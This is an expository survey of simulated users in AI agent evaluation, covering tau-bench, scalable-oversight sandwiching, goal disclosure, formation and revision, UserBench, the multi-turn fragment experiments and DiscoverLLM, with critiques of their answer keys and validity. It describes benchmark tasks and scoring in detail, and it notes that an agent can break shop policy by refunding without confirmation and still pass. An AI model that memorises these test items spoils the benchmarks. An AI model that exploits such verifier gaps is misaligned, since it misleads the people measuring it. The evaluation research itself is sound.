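# Simulated users whose goals are revealed gradually, take shape or change during a task

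## Simulated users and the ways a goal can be unsettled

A simulated user is a program that plays the person an AI agent is working for. It is usually a language model with written instructions about who that person is, what they want and how they talk. The agent, which is being tested or trained, exchanges messages with the simulated user and does a task such as rebooking a flight or drafting an essay. Researchers use simulated users partly because hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and costly, and partly because the instructions are a complete record of what the user wanted, which is hard to get from a real person.

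The planted goal is the full set of requirements that the experimenter fixes in advance and hides from the agent. In the simplest simulators, it is complete before the first message and doesn't change during the conversation. Real people often leave things out, realise what they want when they see a draft, or change their minds. Newer simulators imitate some of this behaviour, but that makes evaluation harder because the planted goal also served as the standard for judging the agent's work.

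### A customer whose goal stays put

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a simple case, set in customer service. In its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, an agent with access to a company's database serves a customer played by a language model. At each turn, the simulated customer receives the conversation so far and an instruction, which the experimenters wrote once and the agent never sees. It then produces either the customer's next message or a marker that ends the conversation. The customer never sees the agent's calls to the database.

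One of these customers is Mei Davis. According to her instruction, she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The shop's rules allow one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. The return would save her 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, so the correct outcome is a return of the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card and no other change to the database. Whatever course the conversation takes, the agent passes if the final database matches that outcome exactly and its messages to Mei contained both figures.

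The ending is the ground truth, the standard known to the experimenter against which the agent's result is judged right or wrong. It is the outcome implied by the planted goal, a paragraph telling the simulated customer what Mei wants, given the shop's stock and rules. This instruction must allow only one outcome. If it did not mention a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might pick a different one on each run, and the database would end up different. To remove such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent against it, read the transcript, revised the instruction and repeated the process. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that the agent nearly always failed.

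An answer key like this allows an automatic check, or verifier, that is fast and unaffected by how charming the agent was. But an agent that issues the refund without asking Mei to confirm has broken the shop's policy and still passes. The key can also be wrong. The curators of *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a subset of the airline tasks hosted at Princeton, found answer keys that contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. *𝜏³-Bench*, which Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released in March 2026, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks. The first version came out in June 2024, so people were still correcting the keys nearly two years later, even though the goals in these tasks never change.

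What a fixed goal does give is repeatability. An experimenter can run the same customer again and again, and any difference in the result comes from the wording of the conversation. Yao and colleagues measure this with a score they write as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ independent attempts at a task. If the agent makes $n$ attempts and succeeds on $c$ of them, the estimate for that task is

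$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the reported figure is the average over tasks. In their published results OpenAI's gpt-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 35% of airline tasks. On eight attempts out of eight, its retail figure fell to about 25%.

### Why oversight researchers want a planted answer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study this problem, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check how well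 they did only at the end.

The experts supply the correct answers, but they are expensive. Bowman and colleagues replaced them with multiple-choice tests whose answers were already known, and openly described this as a simplification. People who could chat with an unreliable model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. However, one participant in each of the two groups of five did far better unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on the exam questions). The published results exclude these two people because the design needs participants who lack the relevant knowledge.

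A planted goal is another stand-in for the expert, and on this point it is a better one, because nobody can have studied it beforehand. The agent has to learn from the conversation that Mei wants whichever option saves more money, and so does any judge, human or model, who reviews the agent's work afterwards. If the judge approves an exchange of the pet bed and the chair, the experimenter can check the key and see that the judge was wrong. The goal is not perfectly hidden, since an agent that assumes most customers like saving money will sometimes be right about Mei without asking her. The test is also narrower than Cotra's. It shows whether the agent and the judge recovered what somebody wanted, which is a different skill from, say, knowing medicine.

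### Disclosure, formation, revision and task switch

All of this assumes that the user had the whole goal from the start. People depart from that assumption in several ways, and the answer key stays valid in only some of them.

In disclosure, the user already has a requirement and tells the agent about it during the conversation, so the goal does not change. For example, someone ordering a birthday cake knows that one guest has a nut allergy and mentions it when the baker asks.

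A couple who want their kitchen "warmer" may discover, on seeing paint cards, that they want terracotta and cannot bear yellow. This is formation, in which the user comes to have a requirement only after the agent asks about it, shows something or explains something. The couple have learned something about what they want. Whether the goal itself has changed is more contentious, but simulators generally treat the preference for terracotta as having existed from the start.

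In a revision, the user replaces a requirement they have already stated, as when a traveller who asked for a Friday flight asks for Saturday instead because a meeting has moved. In a task switch, the user moves to a different task that carries over some of the earlier details. For example, once the flight is booked, the same traveller might ask for a hotel in the same city on the same dates. Both change the goal itself, and an answer key written for the Friday flight marks the correct Saturday booking as a failure.

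Disclosure and formation can look identical in a transcript, since in both a new requirement might first appear in the fourth message. They differ in how the user would have responded if the agent had asked about it at the start. The cake customer would have answered, while the couple would have said they weren't sure. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds its simulator around this difference. Its simulated user may know that a poem should include a pet but not yet have settled on a cat. Asking "what type of pet?" then won't help, but a draft with a cat in it might.

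*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) makes a similar criticism of shopping simulators. A novice hiker who has never heard of lug depth (how deep the tread is on a boot's sole) has no preference about it to report, but the usual simulated shopper is an "expert user" who can answer any question about any feature. The paper adds that this rewards undesirable behavior in the agent, whose best strategy is to ask as many questions as possible at the start.

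### The same distinctions in symbols

Yao and colleagues describe each of their tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard piece of mathematics for acting on incomplete information. There is a state, meaning everything that is currently the case. The agent acts, the state changes, and the agent observes something and acts again. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so any history that matters has to be part of the state. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of it. They write the whole as

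$$(S, A, O, T, R, U)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the actions, $O$ the observations, $T$ the transition function that takes a state and an action to a new state and an observation, $R$ the reward, and $U$ the set of instructions.

In the customer-service tasks, the state has a database part and a user part, which consists of the instruction and the chat history. A database call always has the same effect, but the same message to the customer can get different replies because a language model samples them. The reward is $r = r_{action} \times r_{output}$, where $r_{action}$ is 1 if the final database is correct and $r_{output}$ is 1 if the agent gave the customer the information she needed. Each factor is 0 otherwise.

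For goals that move, it helps to split the hidden state more finely:

$$s_t = (G, g_t, h_t, w_t)$$

Here $G$ is the planted goal. The goal state $g_t$ is what the simulated user wants and can express at turn $t$, which may be less than $G$. The conversation so far is $h_t$, and $w_t$ is the rest of the world, such as the database. The agent sees $h_t$ and whatever its tools return about $w_t$. After each message $a_t$ from the agent, an update rule $F$ decides what happens to the goal state:

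$$g_{t+1} = F(g_t, a_t; G)$$

For Mei Davis, $g_t = G$ at every turn and $F$ does nothing. The same holds for disclosure, perhaps surprisingly. The cake customer's goal state is complete from the start and only $h_t$ grows, so a simulator of disclosure needs a rule about when to speak and no rule about what to want. In formation the goal state grows towards the planted goal:

$$g_0 \subseteq g_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq G$$

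The rule that Kim and colleagues use has this shape. After each response from the agent, the user gains whichever refinements were within reach and which the response either asked about or displayed, and keeps all the earlier ones. (They arrange the refinements as a tree, from vague to specific.)

Revision breaks the chain, because something has to leave. The planted goal now needs a time index of its own, and replacing requirement $x$ with requirement $y$ gives

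$$G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{x\}) \cup \{y\}$$

In a task switch, $G_{t+1}$ is a new set of requirements that keeps some part of $G_t$. Neither change has to be a response to the agent; the traveller's meeting would have moved regardless of what the agent said. If $G$ is fixed, the reward can be based on comparing the final result with it, but if $G$ changes over time, someone has to decide which $G_t$ to use.

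The world can change during a task while the user's goal stays fixed. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well as the agent, so a customer with a phone problem can switch off airplane mode on a mock phone when the agent suggests it. The process becomes decentralized because both of them can now change $w_t$, but the customer's goal is still working mobile data. Tying the customer to a mock phone also made the simulation more reliable. The paper reports a simulator error rate of 16% in these telecom tasks, with 6% critical errors, against 40% and 12% in the older retail tasks. The simulated retail customers only had to follow one fixed instruction, so error rates could be higher still when the simulator must also track a changing goal.

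### Older accounts of not knowing what one wants

The idea that users cannot state their goals long predates language models. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) criticised the way most search systems then worked, which was to return the document most like the request. This assumes that searchers can specify what they need. Belkin and colleagues argued that people search because they have noticed a gap in their knowledge, an "anomalous state of knowledge", and usually cannot describe what would fill it. They also expected the gap, and the searcher's view of the problem, to change with each exchange with the system, which is roughly an informal update rule. Only two of the 35 people in their design study had needs that seemed to suit ordinary matching of documents to requests, but this count is suggestive at best because it rests on the researchers' own judgement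 of what would be appropriate.

Kim and colleagues credit Donald Schön, who wrote about how professionals think while they work, among others, with the view that people come to understand a problem by trying out solutions to it. The recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote in Hayes and Flower's *Writing as Problem Solving* (1980) show something similar, and also show writers revising goals they had already set. One writer, who had to cover the arguments for and against abortion for a hostile audience, decided early on to include a woman's right to limit the size of her family. About halfway through, she returned to the point and dropped it because her readers would not share the view. Another writer started with separate aims concerning individual freedom, the impact of technology and attitudes to scientific analysis, and after considerable work combined them under one heading.

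The first writer's case is one of revision, which a goal state that only grows cannot represent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator ignores users who abandon or backtrack on an intent. Hayes and Flower's model of the writing process also had no mechanism for changing goals, and they did not think they had the data to specify one.

Research on choice raises a more basic doubt about whether people have a settled preference to uncover. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews two decades of experiments, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers there considered two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. When people chose between the bets, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at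 which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the second about 88% of the time. Even among those who had just chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second. Economists who tried to discredit this finding ended up reproducing it.

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while somebody is eliciting it, so the answer depends partly on how they are asked. However, the reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like dinners and cinema passes, and they disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Still, an ordinary conversation with an AI agent does little to enforce consistency in this way. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) similarly argue that shoppers have limited capacity to process information, often lack well-defined preferences, and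 build them with whatever strategy the task calls for. Saracay and colleagues cite that work as a basis for their simulated shopper.

The simulators model only part of the theory. If the form of a question helps create the preference, two equally competent agents could leave the same person wanting different boots, and an answer key written beforehand might fit neither outcome. Saracay and colleagues avoid this by giving each simulated shopper a hidden target item, whose features determine every preference the shopper can form. Kim and colleagues do something similar, but acknowledge that their agent can only bring out what the user was already disposed to want, whereas a real person with no initial direction might build the whole goal in conversation, giving the agent much more influence over it.

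## Complete goals disclosed a little at a time

Revealing a goal gradually doesn't change the goal or its answer key, so the simulator's designer only has to decide when the user mentions each requirement and how plainly. One rule for making these choices lowered the scores of a range of 2025 models by more than a third on problems they could otherwise solve.

### Answering only what the agent asks

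Under the strictest rule, the simulated user volunteers nothing. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) introduces VagueBench, a benchmark of vague requests in which the user has a list of hidden details and reveals only those that precisely match the agent's question. For example, the rules count "any requirements for your meal?" as matching only the detail labelled "scenario", so the user withholds all the others, even closely related ones. If the agent asks about the same detail again, the user repeats the answer or points out that it came up earlier, and the agent earns no further credit.

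This makes the test repeatable, since the same question gets the same kind of answer on every run. It also makes the simulated user oddly literal. A real customer with a nut allergy in the family would surely mention it when asked about requirements for a meal.

*FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test for finance agents, has a slightly looser rule. Its user has a trading strategy and states only the parts that the agent asks about or proposes. If a proposal conflicts with the strategy, the user objects and says what it wants instead, so the agent can learn the strategy as well from a wrong guess as from a question. The benchmark also checks the transcript with a phrase matcher and a language model to measure what the user disclosed, rather than assuming that the simulator obeyed its prompt.

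This precaution is sensible because language models playing users tend to be too helpful. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work on an "easy mode", in which simulated users volunteered details before being asked and agents' success rates rose above the human baseline. The paper itself covers companion chatbots, where a user may need some encouragement before opening up, so what the user discloses depends on how the agent behaves, and asking a lot of questions isn't enough.

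Two of its checks show that the results depend on the simulator. When the experimenters removed the information that controls disclosure in each example, the agents' ranking changed more than noise would explain, although no single agent's score changed detectably. When they had GPT-5.1 play the user, the ranking barely changed but every agent's score rose.

### Hints, and a free detail after three turns

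The simulated traveller in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) hints at preferences without stating them, and brings one up unprompted if the agent goes too long without asking a useful question.

Each scenario names a trip and two to four things to book, out of flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The traveller has two to four preferences about each, drawn from a pool of 82 preferences with 902 ways of hinting at them. For instance, a traveller who wants a direct flight talks about a packed schedule and keeping travel time short.

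After every message from the agent, GPT-4o, which plays the traveller, sorts the message into one of four kinds:

- A concrete question about a preference the traveller has gets a hint at that preference, and only one preference per question.
- A concrete question about anything else gets a stock reply that the traveller has no preference there, or may have mentioned it already.
- A general question gets a stock reply that it is too vague. "Do you have any preferences for the car?" falls into this group.
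- Ordinary conversation gets a neutral answer with no preference in it.

If the agent sends three messages in a row without getting a hint, the traveller reveals one of the remaining preferences at random. Qian and colleagues count these preferences separately from those the agent obtained by asking.

The simulated user's refusal to answer general questions is the least realistic part of this setup. Most people would answer a question about the car by saying what they wanted from it. But the rule lets the experimenters count good questions, and the free hints keep a poor questioner from getting stuck.

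The agent can also search a mock database. For each booking, the database holds one best option (the cheapest that meets every preference), two others that meet every preference, ten that violate at least one, and five that are irrelevant or absurd, such as a 1,000-hour flight costing a million dollars. The best option scores 1.0, the other two correct ones score 0.8 each, and the rest score 0. The scenario's score is the average over its bookings. An agent that ignored the traveller, discarded the five irrelevant or absurd options and picked at random from the other 13 would average 0.2.

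The best models of mid-2025 did not do much better than that. When they could give only one option per booking, GPT-4o scored 0.33, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.32 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.31, while several smaller models scored 0.2 or less. (These figures cover 471 test scenarios. The text of *UserBench* gives 417, but its three difficulty tiers add up to 471.) Claude learned 34% of the traveller's preferences, the most of any model, and 26 percentage points of that came from its own questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received more preferences without asking (18%) than by asking (11%).

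Agents that uncovered more preferences did not reliably make better bookings. Claude uncovered more than GPT-4o but scored slightly lower, perhaps because it misread some hints or lost track of them when choosing. The evidence is clearest in a second version of the test, where the agent could name several options per booking and was scored on the best one. GPT-4o's score more than doubled, to 0.71, while the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains to guessing and to covering many options at once. The final score is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent understood its user, at least when wrong guesses carry little penalty, and the number of preferences obtained by asking is more informative.

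Longer conversations did not reliably help either. A scenario's difficulty depended mostly on how many preferences were attached to a single booking. For the same total number of preferences, models did better when the preferences were spread over several bookings.

### One fragment per turn

*UserBench* does not show how much of the difficulty comes from gradual disclosure, because it has no condition in which the agent hears every preference at the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, designed their experiment to compare gradual disclosure with full disclosure at the start. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into fragments, which they call shards. The tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents.

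One of the maths problems asks how long Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the cut-up version, the first fragment is only the question, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other fragments separately give the occasion, the rate, the target and the melting. The right answer is five hours, but an agent that has heard the rate and the target and answers before hearing about the melting will say three.

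A language model proposed how to split each instruction into fragments and reworded them so that, after the first, they made sense in any order. To test whether any information had been lost, the researchers joined the fragments back together, both in order and shuffled, and discarded any instruction on which models scored less than 80% of their score on the original. Two of the researchers checked the remaining instructions by hand.

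During the conversation, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the fragments, picks the one that best fits what the agent has just said, and rewords it to suit. It reveals at most one per turn, so an agent that asks five questions at once still has to wait for most of the answers. Nobody tells the agent that information is missing. The conversation ends when the agent gives a correct answer or the fragments run out, so an agent can answer wrongly several times without a direct penalty.

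Laban and colleagues compared these conversations with two single-message conditions, in which the agent received either the original instruction or all the fragments as a list. Models kept 95% of their original performance with the list, so the cutting and rewording had done little damage to the problems. When the same fragments arrived one at a time, performance fell by 39% on average across 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of the time, went from 98% to 36% on tool calls and from 90% to 64% on school maths. The two reasoning models in the group, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

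An average can fall for two quite different reasons. Suppose a model drops from 90% to 60% over ten problems. It may now solve six of them every time and the other four never, in which case it has lost some ability. Or it may solve nine of them about two times in three, and then a person who got a bad answer could simply start again. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and computed two figures from the ten scores $S$ for each instruction:

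$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude ($A$) is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability ($U$) is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Disclosing the instruction in fragments lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

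So most of the loss is unreliability, partly because of how aptitude is defined. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. On those, a model that succeeds in only two runs out of ten still has a 90th percentile score of 100, so a fall from ten successes to two would not count as lost aptitude. It is fair to conclude that the model can still succeed sometimes, but those successes may be rare.

Judging from the transcripts, models seem to go wrong because they tend to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on the faulty attempt when new information arrives. Removing most of the randomness from the models' output didn't fix the problem, and in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two fragments was enough to cause it. Repetition helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the full instruction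 and 59% with fragments. It scored 65% when the user repeated all earlier fragments at every turn, and 77% when the user restated everything in one last message. The second remedy is hard to apply outside a simulation, since nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

Laban and colleagues think their figures probably underestimate how often this would happen with real people, because their simulated users never give up in frustration and have always supplied everything needed by the end. They cite an experiment in which annotators who had to reproduce a complete instruction through a chat window revealed all of it only 34% of the time.

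*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the simulated user is too passive. The simulated user lets the agent's wrong assumptions stand and moves on to the next fragment, whereas a person who knows about the melting and hears "three hours" may well object on the spot. Adding a second model between user and agent to spell out what the user's messages implied recovered much of the lost performance. Both criticisms seem right, though they have opposite implications, so the 39% is best read as the performance lost with one particular kind of user, who eventually provides all the information but says little and corrects nothing.

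### The fragment test on 2026 models

The effect is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison in September 2026 on 627 instructions from the same six kinds of task. The gap between the full instruction and the fragments was 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for the much older GPT-4o. They scored only the agent's last answer, whereas in the original experiment a conversation ended successfully as soon as the agent gave a correct answer. The newer models are therefore better compared with GPT-4o in this study than with the 2025 averages.

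Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply but the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Tool calls improved by 22 points, while coding got worse by 13, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are often worth keeping. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded and 15% of the successful ones failed. An agent's earlier text is evidently part of the problem, but removing it closes little of the overall gap.

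*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) mostly uses conversations that mix disclosure with revisions, but in one condition the user only adds missing details, twice after the opening message. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% on school maths, from 80% to 76% on database queries, from 86% to 80% on software repairs and from 65% to 46% on web search. The web search drop looks unreliable, because the same model scored 57% on those tasks when the conversation also contained revisions and changes of task, which ought to be harder. On short maths problems, at least, a mid-2026 model scores almost as well when a couple of details arrive late.

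### A fixed task behind a vague request

All these simulated users could state their whole goal if the rules allowed it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) loosens the assumption that users can do this, but keeps the planted goal fixed. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the same framework that Yao and colleagues used for customer service.) The hidden part of the POMDP's state consists of the full task specification, which never changes, and the user's current intent, which changes and is a sentence or two long. These correspond to the planted goal $G$ and the goal state $g_t$.

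The intent starts at one of three levels of vagueness. For a toy excavator truck, the abstract version is "I need something to keep him busy". The moderate version is a request for a fun toy that will hold his attention, and the concrete version describes a small child who loves big construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys.

At each turn, one language model plays the user and answers the agent using only the current intent. It is told to keep answers short, volunteer nothing, and say it isn't sure if the question goes beyond that intent. A second language model, which can see the full specification, then moves the intent towards it as far as the latest exchange justifies, or leaves the intent unchanged if nothing new came up. If the agent asks whether the boy likes vehicles, the user may have no answer yet but a clearer wish one turn later. The design therefore falls between disclosing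 a goal and forming one, though ordinary questions are enough to develop the user's intent here, which is not true of every preference.

The study measures only whether the agent works out which task the user means, and the agent never has to carry the task out. The experimenters place the true specification among 14 alternatives. In shopping, the alternatives are the top Amazon results for a similar search. In the other two domains, professional assignments from the GDPval benchmark and command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench, a language model writes them by changing details such as a deadline, a price or the number of training steps.

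After every turn, the agent ranks all 15 candidates in a separate thread. The experimenters can then track its best guess without putting the list in the conversation, where the agent could read it out to the user. For the two domains with machine-written alternatives, they also checked that a model couldn't identify the true task without any conversation. It ranked the true task first 3% of the time in one domain and 7% in the other, compared with 6.7% by chance.

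When the agent decides that it knows enough, it ends the conversation, and its ranking at that point counts. One measure is simply how often the true task comes first. The other is a reward that gives partial credit for a near miss and charges a little for each turn. With the true task at position $k$ after $T$ turns, it is

$$1.5\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{14}\right) - 0.02\,T$$

With abstract users, 14 models on average identified the right task 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line jobs. Accuracy varied widely between models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 61% on the command-line jobs and GPT-5.4 reaching 25%. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after one or two turns in every domain, while the small Qwen3.5-9B continued for six to eight and was at most about three points more accurate. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they may well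 do better with more reasoning.

Starting from a concrete request raised the averages to 88% in professional work and 78% in command-line jobs, but only to 28% in shopping. The shopping alternatives are real listings for similar products, and an agent that can't see them can't know which differences to ask about. A working shopping assistant would look at the listings, so some of the failure in shopping probably comes from this set-up and not from poor questioning.

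Dai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B against the simulated shopper. Its accuracy with abstract users rose from 15% to 24%. The share of conversations in which it was both wrong and confident changed more, falling from 53% to 19%, mostly because it was more often unsure when it was wrong.

### People in place of the agent and the user

To test how well people would do in the agent's position, Dai and colleagues recruited 50 people online. Each questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns and then ranked the 15 products. They put the right one first 48% of the time. The study's summary compares this with the models' 22 to 32%, but the two figures come from different conditions. The human test used concrete users and covered only five products. On the same items, the typical model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 37%. The standard errors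 are 7 and 6 points, so the people's lead over GLM-5.1 could easily be chance.

The results also vary by product. Nearly all the models found the dog treats almost every time and the travel mug almost never. People found the dog treats and the antacid 67% of the time each. Most models did better than that on the dog treats, but none exceeded 39% on the antacid.

People did worst on the other measure, average reward, scoring 0.64 while the models scored between 0.70 and 1.10. This would mean that people were badly wrong when they missed, but the figure doesn't fit the published formula. People ranked the right dog treats first in two sessions out of three, which alone should give an average reward of at least 0.70, even if every session ran to 15 turns. The reported value is 0.675. The turns or the scale may differ for the human sessions, and until this is explained, the comparison of rewards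 is weak evidence.

In a further, more persuasive test, the experimenters gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and asked them to pick the product. Median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models beat the people who had asked the questions. So these models could often identify the product once they had the right information, but they lacked a good way of getting it. The test doesn't show whether the people asked better questions or just more of them.

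The other human study tests the simulated user. Each of 75 people supplied an Amazon product from their purchase history, and one of three models tried to identify it. The experimenters then built a simulated user for each product and ran the models again. Pooled results were similar: the models were correct 40.9% of the time after 13.2 turns with real people, and 42.0% of the time after 12.5 turns with simulated users. Dai and colleagues conclude that their simulator captures how people specify what they want.

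They also argue that the changing intent is what makes the simulation work. When they kept the intent fixed at its concrete starting point, all three models earned higher rewards in fewer turns. They attribute this to the fixed user being too transparent, and say that gradual change brings the simulation closer to real people. However, the average rewards for each model only partly support this explanation.

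| Agent | Real users | Simulated, intent evolves | Simulated, intent frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

For the two Qwen models, the evolving simulator is clearly the better match. For GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three by this measure, real users were much more like the frozen one. The evolving version scored 1.00 in the separate freezing experiment, but that doesn't change this result. On number of turns, however, the evolving simulator is closer even for GPT-5.4, with 11.9 turns for real people, 10.2 for the evolving intent and 8.1 for the frozen one. The pooled result is close partly because the simulator was too hard for GPT-5.4 and too easy for Qwen3.5-9B, and these errors cancel out. With about 25 people per model, none of this is very firm. But if the mismatch for GPT-5.4 is real,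 the simulator may underrate agents that are good at drawing people out.

The validation has a larger gap. Dai and colleagues compared simulated users at the concrete level with real users, all of whom had already bought the product and knew exactly what they were describing. The 22 to 32% comes from the abstract level, where nobody has compared simulated users with real people. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison would be hard to arrange. Someone who really only wants "something to keep him busy" has no particular product in mind yet, so there is no right answer to score the agent against.

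## Goals that take shape when the user sees a draft

People who can't describe what they want can often say what is wrong with a draft. The simplest way to simulate this is to give the simulated user a finished piece of work that the agent can't see, and have the user compare each draft with it. The drafts bring out details that the agent might never have asked about, but the user's goal is complete from the start. Kim and colleagues' *DiscoverLLM* goes further by simulating a user who can't express the details until the agent has named or shown something close to them.

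### Comparing each draft with a hidden reference

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate an existing Python function or web page. A language model that can see the original plays the user.

In the programming task, the agent starts with a short description of the function and the names of its inputs. It has up to ten rounds to ask questions, which the user answers briefly in plain language without code. The agent succeeds if its finished function passes all ten hidden tests.

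In each round of the web-page task, the agent sends a page, a browser renders it, and the user compares the result with the original and describes the differences. The agent's instructions warn that the user sees only the picture and can't read questions, so the agent has to send a draft to learn anything. An image model called CLIP measures how similar the final page looks to the original.

Conversation helped a lot. In the results from March 2025, GPT-4o wrote a correct function 16% of the time from the description alone and 40% of the time after talking to the user. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B went from 7% to 22%. On web pages, GPT-4o's similarity score rose from 68.6 to 78.1 out of 100. It's hard to know how much a ten-point gain matters, but Zhou and colleagues also checked which page was closer to the original on each task. About 24% of the time, it was the page GPT-4o made without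 feedback, not the one it made after several rounds of comments.

The goal is fixed here, but the user's account of it can vary. One of the published programming conversations concerns a function that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe. Unless the tribe already has recognition, the original code requires an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25 and three documents. One agent learned the 25% figure from its second set of questions. Although the user could see the number in the code, it told another agent in four replies that it wasn't sure of the ratio, and that agent's final function ignored the ratio. In a web-page conversation, the user described the text on the original page as centred, then as right-aligned and purple, then as centred and blue. It also called the original "the ground truth design", a phrase that a real client wouldn't use.

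Zhou and colleagues accept that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the final product. They assume a clear reference because it makes the simulation more reliable, and it also helps with training. During training, a second model that can see the reference grades each of the agent's messages, and the agent learns from those grades without seeing the reference itself. This raised Llama-3.1-8B from 22% to 40% on the programming task, level with GPT-4o. When the grading model couldn't see the reference, the trained agent reached only 31%.

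*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ColBench to test a different kind of reward for asking good questions. It computes how likely the agent was to write its next message with the user's last reply visible, and again with that reply blanked out. The bigger the difference, the more credit goes to the message that prompted the reply. This part of the reward needs no answer key, but it doesn't measure whether the reply changed the agent's plans for the better, so the reward must also include the final test result.

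### Building a tree from a finished piece

The simulated user in *DiscoverLLM* also starts from an existing piece of work, such as a story, a news article or a drawing, but begins with only the vaguest version of its contents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepares the planted goal in four steps.

It first lists the specific requirements that the piece satisfies, leaving out any that its type and topic already imply, such as a haiku having three lines. It then rewrites the list several times, making it more general each time by dropping details, merging requirements or removing them. For example, "tabby cat" becomes "cat" and then "pet". Anything that satisfies the specific version must also satisfy the general one, but not necessarily the other way around.

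The model next arranges all these versions into trees, with each general requirement as the parent of the more specific ones that came before it. A piece has five or six trees on average, covering separate aspects such as subject, tone and structure, and about 27 requirements in total. Finally, the model writes the user's opening request, which mentions a few of the most general requirements. The user knows about only these at the start.

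Kim and colleagues had 38 crowdworkers check a sample of 314 parent-child pairs. In 85.7% of the pairs, the child addressed the same aspect as its parent, and in 85.1% of those, the child was also meaningfully more specific. Kim and colleagues put the share of faulty pairs at about 15%, but a sound pair has to pass both checks, and only about 73% did. They argue that the faults are harmless because every agent faces the same ones. This reasonably defends the comparison between agents, but it doesn't mean the trees represent how people's goals develop any more accurately.

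### When a requirement becomes available

Each requirement is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. The user can state discovered requirements plainly and hint at emerging ones. The user can discover a requirement only after discovering its parent. For example, they must realise that they want a pet before they can decide on a cat.

In the notation used for goal states, let $G$ contain every requirement in the trees and let $g_t$ contain those discovered by turn $t$. The requirements within reach are

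$$\mathcal{R}(g_t) = \{v \in G : \text{parent}(v) \in g_t,\ v \notin g_t\}$$

and the update rule is

$$g_{t+1} = g_t \cup \{v \in \mathcal{R}(g_t) : \phi(a_t, v) = 1\}$$

where $\phi(a_t, v)$ is 1 if the agent's message $a_t$ engages with requirement $v$, and 0 otherwise.

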